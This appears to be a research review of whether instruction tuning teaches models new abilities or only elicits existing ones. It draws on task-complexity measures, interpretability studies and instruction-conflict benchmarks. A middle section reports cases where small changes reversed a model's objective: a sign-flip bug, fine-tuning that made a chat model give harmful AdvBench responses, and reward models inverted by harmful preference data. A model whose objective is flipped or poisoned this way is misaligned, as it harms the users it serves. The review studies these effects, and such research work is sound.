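OLMo3-32B scored 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes). The three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% before any adaptation. The ordinary code that runs a model with an empty prompt is 2,952 bits long, so the adaptation itself added only about 1,400 bits.

A program of about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) raised the score to 78.4%, so six more points took about 275 times as much information. Even the largest programs scored only slightly higher.

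Such a small amount of information can't contain a method for solving maths problems from scratch, so most of the ability must have been in the pretrained weights. But much of the initial gain may come from getting the model to write an answer that the grading program can find. The measure combines the information needed to learn the format with the information needed for any new ability.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared OLMo3-7B at different stages of training. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that code can check, their best program starting from random weights scored 26.6%. A model can get some of these right without understanding anything, since even gibberish can satisfy a rule against commas. Starting from pretrained weights, the best score was 68.5%, with a program of about 2.5 × 10⁷ bits (3 megabytes). On GSM8K, the best score was 1.1% from random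 weights and 67.6% from pretrained weights, with a program of about 5 × 10⁶ bits for the pretrained score.

After post-training, lengthening programs beyond about 10⁴ bits made little difference on either benchmark. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making what the model learned in pretraining easier to access. They acknowledge that the result could be partly explained by the post-training data, which included training data for both benchmarks.

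A more general problem is that the weights θ now include whatever post-training added, and OLMo 3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens. A program can be short because post-training already made the model good at the task, whether it revealed an old ability or taught a new one. SmolLM3's results give some reason to suspect that post-training taught the model something. No program tested raised the pretrained model's maths score above 58.4%, but the post-trained model reached 82.8%.

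*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised tuning can either elicit capabilities a model already has or create new ones, because good demonstrations may contain behaviour the model wouldn't have produced by itself. A drop in task complexity after training could come from either effect.

### Replies to two critiques

Raghavendra and colleagues argued against the superficial alignment hypothesis because maths scores kept rising as they added training examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis shouldn't require a few examples to reach the highest possible score. Some tasks may need a very large amount of information to gain the last few points, so their definition includes a target score.

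This is a fair reply to one part of the critique, because LIMA claimed that a small set of examples was enough to tune a model, not that more examples would never help. But with no fixed limits on b and δ, almost any rising curve fits the new definition, so people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the result is superficial.

The reply also leaves out the experiment in which Raghavendra and colleagues taught a model about 100 news events from after its pretraining. If a compressed description of each event took 200 bits, a program could store them all in 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. By this measure, learning the events would look about as superficial as learning an answer format, although the facts couldn't have come from pretraining. The original hypothesis was about both how much information a model needs and whether that information is new knowledge, but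 the measure captures only the amount.

Lambert raises a different objection in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, arguing that post-training now does more than set a model's tone and giving long chains of reasoning as an example. A low task complexity wouldn't answer this objection, because a short program could produce such behaviour too.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to follow Chen and colleagues in calling only output-layer changes superficial. When they tested output-layer training on OLMo3-7B, it gave neither short programs nor high scores. The size of the layer helps to explain this result. In Llama-2-7B, the output layer has about 131 million weights, or 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits each, which is nearly half a million times the length of the 4,358-bit program. Chen and colleagues' failure to recover all of the maths improvement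 therefore doesn't show that the improvement needs a lot of information.

But a short program can also make a deep change. A sentence in a prompt affects every layer that processes it and can change which task the model does. Chen and colleagues' definition excludes that kind of change, while it may amount to only a few dozen bits when measured by task complexity. The location of a change is at least as relevant as its size to whether tuning changes a model's objective or only its manner.

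### A short change can reverse an objective

Suppose a program uses a model to label film reviews and stores the answer as y. This line of Python reverses every label:

`y = {"positive":"negative","negative":"positive"}[y]`

It has 52 characters, which take 416 bits. If the program classified 95% of reviews correctly before, it now classifies 5% correctly. It uses the same abilities but does the opposite of what the instruction asks.

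More generally, let T′ be the task of giving the opposite of the right answer, and let c be the length of the code that reverses an answer. Adding that code to any program for T gives a program for T′, and adding it to any program for T′ gives one for T. The two complexities can therefore differ by at most c:

| C(T′_δ | θ) − C(T_δ | θ) | ≤ c

Opposite objectives can therefore have almost the same complexity. If tuning adds only a few kilobytes, it can have taught the model only a limited amount of new knowledge, but it could have changed what the model tries to do by almost any amount.

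The target score doesn't determine the objective either, because a model can reach it by always giving a review's usual label if no test instruction requires anything else.

Donoway and colleagues explain why one example can be enough to choose between policies a model already has. If 1,024 rules are equally likely and an example fits only one, the example removes 10 bits of uncertainty about the rule, even if its label is only "yes" or "no". Tuning might select either the intended objective or a proxy in this way, and selecting either could take the same small amount of information.

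Small changes have reversed objectives without destroying ability. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward in reinforcement learning and a penalty that kept the text natural. As a result, the model still wrote fluently but learned to produce "maximally bad output", in this case text with negative sentiment.

Chen and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour with little change in its measured ability. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that changed the assistant's identity. The share of AdvBench responses with the worst grade rose from 0% to 96%, while the model's MMLU score stayed at about 46.5%. They had earlier trained a simple correction to the model's token scores that captured the difference between the base and chat versions. Adding this correction to the fine-tuned model cut the share of worst-grade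 responses to 8%, with an MMLU score of 45.6%.

A small amount of data can also reverse the preferences of reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area inverted its preferences in seven other areas.

The LessWrong post *thoughts on the waluigi effect* discusses a more speculative version of the idea, in which describing a well-behaved character to a model makes the opposite character easier to bring out. Specifying a character X takes −log₂ P(X) bits, where P(X) is the model's prior probability for that character. The claim is that the opposite takes far fewer bits once the original has been specified. The post's objection is that most characters have no exact opposite. Many instructions don't have one either. "Positive" and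 "negative" are easy to swap, but a request for a tiramisu recipe has no single reverse, so a program would need more than a label swap to specify what the model should do instead.

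## What does tuning change inside the model?

Two models can give the same answers but use the instruction differently. The two film-review policies, for example, produce different outputs only when the instruction is unusual. Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the difference directly by measuring which words in the prompt affect the answer or by changing part of the computation.

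Three explanations of what tuning does lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What one would expect inside the model |
| --- | --- |
| Tuning changes only the style of the output | Changes near the output, with the request processed much as before |
| Tuning makes the model use instructions more | Instruction words with more influence on the response |
| Tuning selects a mechanism the base model already had | Parts that handle requests in the base model, which tuning puts to use |

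The second and third can both be true.

A model stores a list of numbers, called an internal state, for each token in the prompt, and each layer updates these states. In a step called attention, each token's state takes in information from other tokens, but only from earlier ones. The model uses the state at the last token to predict the next token. Information about a film review can therefore affect the label only if attention carries it to the tokens after the review.

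### The influence of instruction words

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, compared the base model LLaMA with Vicuna, a tuned version of it. They defined the importance of prompt token n for response token m as the probability that m would lose if n were missing:

importance(n, m) = p(m | context) − p(m | context without n)

If "positive" has a probability of 0.8 with the word "sentiment" in the prompt and 0.3 without it, the importance of "sentiment" is 0.5. Deleting each token in turn would be slow, so the researchers estimated the drop from the gradient, which measures how fast the probability changes as the numbers representing the token change.

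They then rescaled the scores so that the most important prompt token for each response token got 10, and set scores of 7 or less to zero. From the remaining scores, s, they calculated a density for each prompt token:

density = Σs / (Σs⁴)^(1/4)

A token that scores 10 for a single response token has a density of 1. One that scores 10 for each of 16 response tokens has a density of 160/20, or 8. A high density means the token influences many parts of the response.

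Wu and colleagues marked the instruction in each prompt by hand and judged whether each response followed it. The table gives the average density of the instruction words, adjusted to make different prompts comparable:

| Source of prompts | Vicuna, instruction followed | Vicuna, not followed | Vicuna, all responses | LLaMA, all responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
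| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

Instruction words influenced Vicuna's responses more than LLaMA's, as one would expect if tuning makes a model use instructions more. But each model was scored on its own responses, so the gap might mostly reflect how often each one failed to follow the instruction. On the first two sets of prompts, LLaMA's average score is close to Vicuna's average for responses that didn't follow the instruction. Scoring both models on the same responses would give a cleaner comparison.

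The measure also can't show which parts of an instruction the model uses, because a model that used only the list of permitted labels would still depend heavily on instruction words.

In a second analysis, Wu and colleagues examined attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. For each head, they listed the pairs of words it links most strongly and counted how many involved verbs such as "write" and "classify". In the lowest 8 of LLaMA's 32 layers, about 66% of the heads whose count changed had more pairs for a typical instruction verb after tuning, compared with 50% for ordinary verbs. Mistral showed a similar difference in its lowest layers, and neither model showed a statistically reliable difference in higher layers. This is evidence against the idea that tuning changes the model only near its output, although the researchers computed the links from the weights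 alone, and the links may not matter for real prompts.

Base models already respond to instructions to some extent. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) compared models' attention on the same sentences with and without an instruction attached. The instruction changed attention in untuned LLaMA, mostly in the shallower layers. The effect faded in LLaMA's deeper layers but grew in those of Alpaca and Vicuna, which are instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA. Tuning seems to have strengthened the base model's existing response.

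### Information that the answers don't use

Researchers can also test what information a model's internal states contain by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from those states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with models' own answers in six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models had to judge whether German texts (short chat messages, newspaper segments and summaries of textbook chapters) came from a person or an AI.

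Most models gave nearly every text the same answer, so Laubrock ranked the texts by how probable the model made "AI" relative to "human". The score, d′, depends on how often an AI text ranks above a human one:

d′ = √2 × z(share of pairs ranked correctly)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations. Random ranking gives a d′ of 0, ranking 76% of pairs correctly gives about 1, and a negative score means the ranking tends to be backwards.

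The probes' median scores were 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The models' answers scored much lower. With identical prompts, post-training lowered the scores in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average drop was 0.34. Qwen3 8B's score on the newspaper segments fell from −0.36 to −1.01 with post-training, so it usually ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

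A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 1.73 on the chats, better than the typical probe. The probes may have picked up ordinary differences in vocabulary that the models had never connected with the question, so their results don't mean the models had a hidden understanding of authorship.

Laubrock also used public data on a simpler judgment, whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Here the highest possible score was 4.54, and probes reached it in all four of the base models below. The models' own answers scored as follows:

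| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning | After all post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | no separate version | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost everything, even though a probe could perfectly separate true statements from false ones. Instruction tuning largely corrected OLMo 2's answers and fully corrected Apertus's. The score compares the same two answer words before and after tuning, so a more assistant-like style can't explain the improvement.

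Tuning may have taught these models to account for "not". Laubrock trained another probe on statements without negation and applied it to the negated ones. In both base models, the probe ranked false negated statements above true ones, as if it detected only whether the city and the country belonged together. After tuning, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly.

### Combining two versions of a model

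To find where the change takes place, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another, a method called stitching. This works without retraining because both versions come from the same pretrained weights. The table shows how well Apertus, which has 32 layers, judged the authorship of the textbook summaries:

| First 8 layers | Other 24 layers | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
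| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Tuned | Tuned | −0.04 |
| Base | Tuned | 0.59 |
| Tuned | Base | −0.50 |

The lower layers determined the score, so tuning changed more than the last steps before the output. In OLMo 2, the first six tuned layers alone reproduced the whole loss. But both combined versions of Apertus scored outside the range of the two originals, so joining the layers has effects of its own. The results for the chat messages were less clear, because the first eight tuned layers did not reproduce the effect of tuning in either model.

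In a second method, activation patching, Laubrock ran one version of a model but replaced its internal states at certain tokens with those of the other version. The prompt gave the text first and the question afterwards. Halfway through Apertus, at layer 16, the exchanges had these effects:

| Model being run | Score unchanged | Other version's states for the text | Other version's states for the question |
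| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| Base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |

By this depth, the two versions differed mainly in their states at positions after the text. Swapping the states at the text's own positions had little effect. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. Together with the stitching results, this suggests that weight changes in the early layers altered what information passes from the text to the question.

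Tuning sometimes changed the text's own states, though. Below layer 14, these states accounted for part of the difference in Apertus but not in OLMo 2. With the negated statements, stitching located the improvement mainly in layers 9 to 16. Copying only the statement's layer 12 states from the tuned OLMo 2 into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement. Tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represented the statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new representation.

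### Teaching a model which information to use

These comparisons don't show which training data caused the changes. Laubrock therefore tuned the base version of OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and added about 2,000 authorship judgments of news texts. Only the labels for the news texts differed between these two runs:

| Labels for the news texts | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
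| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |

The correct labels greatly improved the answers on two kinds of text but made them worse than chance on the chats, probably because some features typical of AI-written news are more common in human chats than in AI ones. Probes found about as much information about the chats as before.

Laubrock tested this by training a probe on the untuned base model's activations for news and applying it to the chats. The probe's scores for individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models tuned on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the models tuned on random labels. Tuning on correct labels had apparently connected the answer to information that the base model already represented. This fits the idea that tuning selects an existing ability, but here it selected a rule that worked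 for news and failed elsewhere.

The experiment doesn't explain why ordinary post-training made authorship judgments worse, since the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce that loss.

### Large changes in the final layers

Other measurements suggest that tuning changes the final layers most. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how similarly the two versions of each model arranged a set of inputs at each layer, where 1 means identically. In the largest OLMo 2, similarity stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. In the models they fine-tuned themselves, the weights also changed most in the final layers.

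The layers that changed most were not the best ones to tune, which weakens the case that tuning mainly changes output style. Zhao and colleagues tuned one segment of a model at a time, with about the same number of trainable parameters, and tested the results on maths problems from GSM8K. Tuning a middle segment of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for tuning all the layers. Tuning only the top segment of the smallest model gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers.

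The size of a change inside the model does not determine how much it affects the answer. Each layer works on the output of earlier layers, so a small early change can become a large difference later. The final layers determine the choice of words, so a change of style could require large adjustments there without much effect on the substance of the answer.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the states over all the tokens in an input before comparing models, which can hide a change that affects only a few tokens. Laubrock used the same kind of similarity measure at separate positions in OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus. Similarity was at least 0.97 for the tokens of the text, but its median was only 0.65 to 0.85 at the position where the answer begins.

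The papers by Laubrock and by Zhao and colleagues conflict less than their headline findings suggest, although Laubrock sees the stitching results as a departure from the usual view that tuning mainly alters the upper layers. Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between versions of a model. In one model, this changed scores on the MMLU exam questions by at most 0.3 percentage points, too little to show which layers matter. Laubrock tested stitched models on judgments that tuning had clearly changed, so there was a larger effect to locate.

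### Small movements and changed features

How much tuning changes a model depends on how the change is measured. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B IT on four narrow tasks, including natural language inference and maths. This model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment concerns further tuning rather than the step from a base model to an assistant.

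Chopra compared the internal states before and after training in two ways. One used the raw lists of numbers. The other used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often interpret these features, such as one that responds to refusals or to computer code. The table gives the similarity after training on inference, where 1 means that the direction is unchanged:

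| Layer (of 26) | Raw states | Features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Both measures show the most change in the late layer, but the change is large only in the features. Each feature switches on above a threshold, so a small change in the raw state can turn several on or off. The dictionary also came from the original model, so it may describe the tuned model less well. The drop to 0.557 therefore doesn't mean that almost half of what the model represents has changed, or that the changes affect its answers.

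Chopra also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mostly disrupts early layers, because it affected 30 features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But these counts are weak evidence of how many features changed, because the method selects ten features for every unusual direction of change, and it found three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22.

### Which mechanisms were already there

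Minder and colleagues used crosscoders to compare features in base and chat models. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features from both models, showing which features they share and which belong mostly to one. According to Laubrock's summary, much of what chat tuning adds appears at the special tokens that mark the user's and the assistant's turns. These tokens come between the request and the response, so a change there could affect both how the model uses the request and how it begins its answer. Laubrock's own prompts had no such markers, but by the middle layers the change was still in the tokens between the text and the answer.

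*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared the top 20 attention heads that carry task information when an instruction describes the task with the top 20 when worked examples show it. The two sets shared 7 heads in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in another Llama model, both before and after post-training.

Instructions and examples can lead to similar answers through mostly different parts of a model. The base models also had attention heads that carried a task described in words. Tuning may still have changed those heads, even if the overlap between the heads used for instructions and those used for examples stayed the same.

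The idea that tuning changes only style fits the internal evidence least well. Tuning changed which of two fixed answers a model preferred, and weights well below the output layer could account for the difference. These results are compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding that most tokens don't shift.

The evidence that instruction tuning makes models use instructions more is only suggestive. Wu and colleagues' comparison does not separate an instruction's influence from the model's success in following it, but the changes in attention also suggest greater use.

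The view that tuning selects a mechanism the base model already has is the most broadly supported. Untuned LLaMA already changed its attention when given an instruction, and Hewitt and colleagues found that base models could already match requests with responses. Laubrock's training experiment goes further, showing that a small amount of tuning can connect an answer to information the base model already had. But tuning also changed how OLMo 2 represented negated statements, so selection isn't the whole explanation.

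None of these studies tested an instruction that conflicts with the usual task, so it is unclear whether the mechanism that tuning selects also works for unfamiliar requests.

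## Do tuned models obey when an instruction contradicts the usual task?

On an ordinary test, a model that obeys the instruction and one that just does the usual task give the same answers. An instruction-conflict test keeps the input and the permitted answers the same but changes the task, for example by asking for the opposite of a film review's sentiment. Knowing the output format doesn't help a model choose the right label, since both labels are permitted, and a model that labels every review as usual will almost always be wrong.

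### Right answers to the wrong request

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran such tests on five tuned Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They used three tasks, with three datasets for each:

| Task | Usual instruction | Conflicting instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions | Choose the correct option | Choose an incorrect option |
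| Sentiment | Give the text's sentiment | Give the opposite sentiment |
| Arithmetic word problems | Give the answer | Give twice the answer |

For the first two tasks, a model's answer was the permitted label to which it gave the highest next-token probability, so no model could fail by writing an invalid label. For arithmetic, the model wrote a response and a program extracted the final number. The models' reasoning mode was off throughout.

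They graded every answer against the original correct answer, even when the instruction asked for something else. A high score under the conflicting instruction is therefore bad. But a low score isn't necessarily good, because a model that can't do the task will also rarely give the correct answer. Their main measure, the Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR), avoids this problem by counting only the items that the model gets right under the usual instruction:

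IFFR = items right under both instructions / items right under the usual instruction

Suppose two models each answer ten multiple-choice questions, first normally and then with the instruction to choose a wrong option:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right under the usual instruction | 9 | 3 |
| Right under both instructions | 3 | 3 |
| Right under the conflicting instruction | 3 | 3 |
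| IFFR | 3/9 = 33% | 3/3 = 100% |

Both models chose the correct option three times when instructed not to. Model A did so on a third of the questions it could answer, while Model B never changed a correct answer.

The real failure rates fell steeply with model size. These are averages over three wordings of each instruction, in percent:

| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
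| RACE-Middle (reading comprehension) | 95.72 | 97.97 | 80.74 | 25.09 | 4.15 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 79.75 | 92.06 | 36.06 | 20.06 | 0.53 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 93.57 | 84.14 | 36.83 | 49.92 | 8.63 |
| FinancialPhraseBank (financial news) | 97.67 | 94.06 | 32.54 | 57.29 | 2.38 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic) | 60.83 | 24.21 | 25.23 | 4.19 | 5.61 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 60.69 | 21.51 | 19.91 | 5.19 | 17.73 |

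The smallest model was already fairly good at reading comprehension. It chose the correct option 70% of the time when asked to and 69% of the time when asked not to, so the instruction made almost no difference. One would expect this from a model that recognises a multiple-choice question and answers it. A confused model that guesses would choose the correct answer only about 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two sentiment labels.

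The largest model (27B) almost always did what the instruction asked. It couldn't have done this by giving the usual answer to familiar inputs, so it must have used the part of the instruction that said which task to do.

The low failure rates on arithmetic are weaker evidence that models obey, because a wrong answer that is neither the original number nor its double still counts as compliance. This can't happen with two sentiment labels, where a model that doesn't give the true label must give the opposite one. The 2B model's rate of 21.51% on MultiArith is also based on only about 11 problems, those it solved out of 180 under the usual instruction. The smallest model gave the correct answer more often when told to double it (14.8%) than when told to answer normally (8.7%).

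MultiArith is also the main exception to the improvement with size. The 27B model solved 97% of the problems but returned the undoubled answer to 17.73% of those, over three times the 9B model's rate. Farajidizaji and Raina don't establish why. The standard deviation across the three wordings was 8.8 points, so the best and worst wordings differed by at least 15 points. On another arithmetic dataset, Calc-asdiv-a, the 27B model's failure rate was only 1.41%.

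Wording mattered most for mid-sized models. All three wordings told the model to identify the text's sentiment and then give the opposite label. On financial news, the 9B model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across wordings, so its best and worst must have differed by more than 80. Its average failure rate was 57%, but it mostly obeyed one wording and mostly ignored another. Choi's experiments on paraphrases couldn't show whether a model consistently used an instruction or consistently ignored it, but here the model evidently followed the request only in some wordings.

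### Swapped and arbitrary labels

Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, had earlier changed what the labels meant. A verbalizer is the rule that assigns an output word to each class. They used three kinds:

| Kind of label | Positive review | Negative review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | positive | negative |
| Arbitrary | foo | bar |
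| Swapped | negative | positive |

The instruction stated the rule, and the prompt contained no worked examples. An answer counted as correct if it matched the requested label. With swapped labels, a model that obeys should score near 100%, one that guesses near 50%, and one that gives the usual label near 0%.

The tests covered nine two-class datasets on sentiment, natural language inference, paraphrases, and whether a sentence is subjective. Small models did worse with arbitrary labels than with natural ones, but the gap almost disappeared in ChatGPT and GPT-4. Those two models could use a rule given only in the prompt, since nothing about a film review suggests the label "foo".

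Swapped labels were much harder. When the two ordinary label names changed places, even ChatGPT and GPT-4 averaged about 50% accuracy. This average reflects large differences between datasets rather than guessing. On film reviews, the swap lowered GPT-4's accuracy by only 5 points and slightly improved ChatGPT's. On SICK, an inference dataset, it lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 99 points and ChatGPT's by 96. GPT-4 gave the requested label for nearly every film review but the usual label for nearly every inference problem.

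The same model can therefore seem to have learned either policy, depending on the task. Li and colleagues suspect that inference takes more reasoning, leaving the model less able to swap the labels as well. Asking the models to think step by step greatly improved their inference scores but hardly affected sentiment, which supports this explanation. Both models then beat random guessing on average, although ChatGPT was still 17 points below its score with natural labels and GPT-4 was 24 points below.

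The difficulty also depended on which words were swapped. The largest model in each family did best when "1" and "0" were swapped, less well with "yes" and "no", and worst with the ordinary label names. The extra step of reversing an answer doesn't seem to explain this difference, because all three swaps require it. The models apparently had more trouble using a word for its opposite when its usual meaning in the task was stronger.

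These results seem at odds with Jerry Wei and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning made models worse at learning swapped labels from worked examples. A tuned model may rely on the labels' ordinary meanings when it has to infer the rule, but follow a new rule for some tasks when the instruction states it.

### An extra step after the answer

An instruction can also depart from the usual task without reversing it. Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *KCIF*, took multiple-choice questions from five existing datasets and asked models to do something simple with the answer, such as print it in capitals, spell it backwards, or add one if it was a number. They had 13 such instructions, and let the models write out their reasoning first. The table compares the average score on these with the score for giving the correct option's label:

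| Model | Score for the label | Average loss with changed answers | Share of the score lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.36 | 0.33 | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.75 | 0.39 | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.81 | 0.30 | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.29 | 36.2% |

The 14B and 72B models answered almost the same number of questions correctly, but the 14B model's performance fell much more when the instruction required it to change those answers. Ordinary accuracy would not have shown most of that difference.

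Some of the 13 instructions test more than obedience, though. Spelling an answer backwards is hard for a model that processes text in tokens of several letters. Another instruction was to sort the wrong options and join their last letters into a string. A model could interpret both requests correctly and still make a mistake in carrying them out.

When Murthy and colleagues asked models for the text of the correct option instead of its label, scores fell by about 20% on average, and some models still gave the label. Copying a few words from the prompt takes no special skill, so these errors seem to come from the habit of answering with a label. GPT-4o lost only 4 points on this instruction.

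The tests also included instructions that shouldn't have changed the output, such as adding one to the answer "if it is a number" when the answer was a word. Most of these instructions still lowered the strongest models' scores by 10 to 15%. A model that always did the usual task would have been unaffected, so these errors come from responding to the added instruction but applying it incorrectly.

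### When the format itself is the problem

Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, found that many tuned models fail even to produce permitted labels, which is what sceptics think instruction tuning teaches. They gave 20 models the same MMLU exam questions with options labeled by letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and told them to respond with only the label. Accuracy averaged 63.06% with numbers, 42.16% with letters and 32.62% with Roman numerals. Llama-3.1-70B scored 80.6% with numbers and 8.4% with Roman numerals.

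Most of the gap seems to come from invalid labels. On a harder version of the exam, 99% of answers were permitted labels when the options had numbers, but only 51% were with letters and 44% with Roman numerals. Many models gave a number when instructed to use another kind of label. This is strange because multiple-choice options usually have letters, so habit should have favoured letters. Part of the effect may come from the setup, since the strict scoring would count "A. Bladder" as wrong when the correct answer was "A", and all the models ran in a compressed 4-bit form.

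The instruction did help some models a great deal. When Lim and Lim removed only the instruction from the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score with Roman numerals fell by 42 points. That model must have been using the instruction to choose its answer format.

In another version of the test, Lim and Lim deleted the text of every option and left only the labels. Models chose the "correct" letter 13.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, which the paper took as a basic failure to follow instructions. But a question with four blank options has no correct answer, and a model that pointed this out would have scored zero.

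A model can also follow an instruction in one version and fail when the request changes slightly. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, made nine variants of each of the 541 program-checked prompts in IFEval. Three variants reworded the prompt, three added a harmless extra requirement, and three changed a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model passed only if it satisfied the original and all nine variants:

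| Model | Original prompts | All ten versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% |

Passing ten tests is harder than passing one, so some drop is expected. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each version and the results were independent, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰). It did better than that because its failures were concentrated in certain prompts. Rewording alone had a limited effect, since GPT-5 passed the original and all three reworded versions 90.4% of the time.

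These prompts also rarely conflict with a familiar task, and the checks mostly test surface form. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a degenerate strategy scored 17.55 on IFEval, close to GPT-2's 19.72. A high score shows that a model can meet stated requirements, but it is little evidence of what the model does when a requirement contradicts the usual task.

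### Reasoning models and newer systems

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests this directly. Its developers listed habits they thought supervised tuning teaches, such as answering correctly, writing comments in code and using bullet points, then wrote 1,012 prompts in Chinese and English that mostly ask for the opposite. One kind of prompt gives ten easy questions and tells the model to get exactly five of them right. Another kind, called question correction, gives a flawed question without saying so, and the model should point out the flaw. For example, one problem asks how many televisions two workshops assemble in 20 days, but none of the four options is the correct total of 1,520.

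These are the scores on the English prompts, which a language model graded:

| Model | Deliberately wrong answers | Question correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 93.9 | 62.6 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 90.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75.3 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 57.4 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, instruct | 14.3 | 27.0 |

Models that reason before answering were generally much better at giving wrong answers on request. The two Qwen3 versions were trained separately, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference between them. But when the developers ran Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, the overall score was consistently lower with it off. A larger Qwen3 instruct model ranked 5th on IFEval but only 15th on this benchmark, so success with ordinary requirements didn't predict success with unusual ones.

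Question correction reverses the pattern for Qwen3, since the version that reasons was worse at noticing that no option was right. The task literally tells the model to pick an option, but the desired response is not to pick one. If *The Atomic Instruction Gap* had used the same standard, it would have given credit to a model that objected to four blank options. The overall score on the benchmark that includes question correction therefore combines two different abilities, doing what an instruction says and doing what the user would want.

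*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage for reasoning. A prompt describes a football shootout with altered rules, such as a point for every miss or a win for the lowest score, and the model has to name the winner. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a large Nemotron model from Nvidia, were right every time. Models without special reasoning training scored around 90% and had more trouble when a miss earned the point. All of these models could write out their working, unlike the Qwen3.5 models in the conflict tests.

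Together with the step-by-step results for GPT-4, this suggests that many failures happen because a model has to solve the problem and alter the answer before writing anything. It may have processed the unusual request but have too little computation left to carry it out. That wouldn't explain why some models keep giving an option's label when told to give its text, since giving the text requires hardly any computation.

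No published test of instructions that contradict the usual task seems to cover the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest results are the *Inverse IFEval* scores that ByteDance Seed published alongside its Seed2.0 models. They cover nine slightly older systems, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and range from 69.3 to 80.9. The best overall scores in the original paper were about 76, so the newer systems were only slightly better on this benchmark.

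The newest models very probably obey a simple reversal almost every time, since Qwen3.5-27B, a far weaker model, already did so on most of the datasets without any written reasoning. But instruction following degraded substantially when *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on long coding projects in which the user makes a series of requests. Every model was also less likely to follow all of the user's rules about how to do the work than to meet all of the requirements for what the code should do. Running the finished code would not have shown that a model had broken the rules about how to do the work.

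### Misunderstanding, inability and habit

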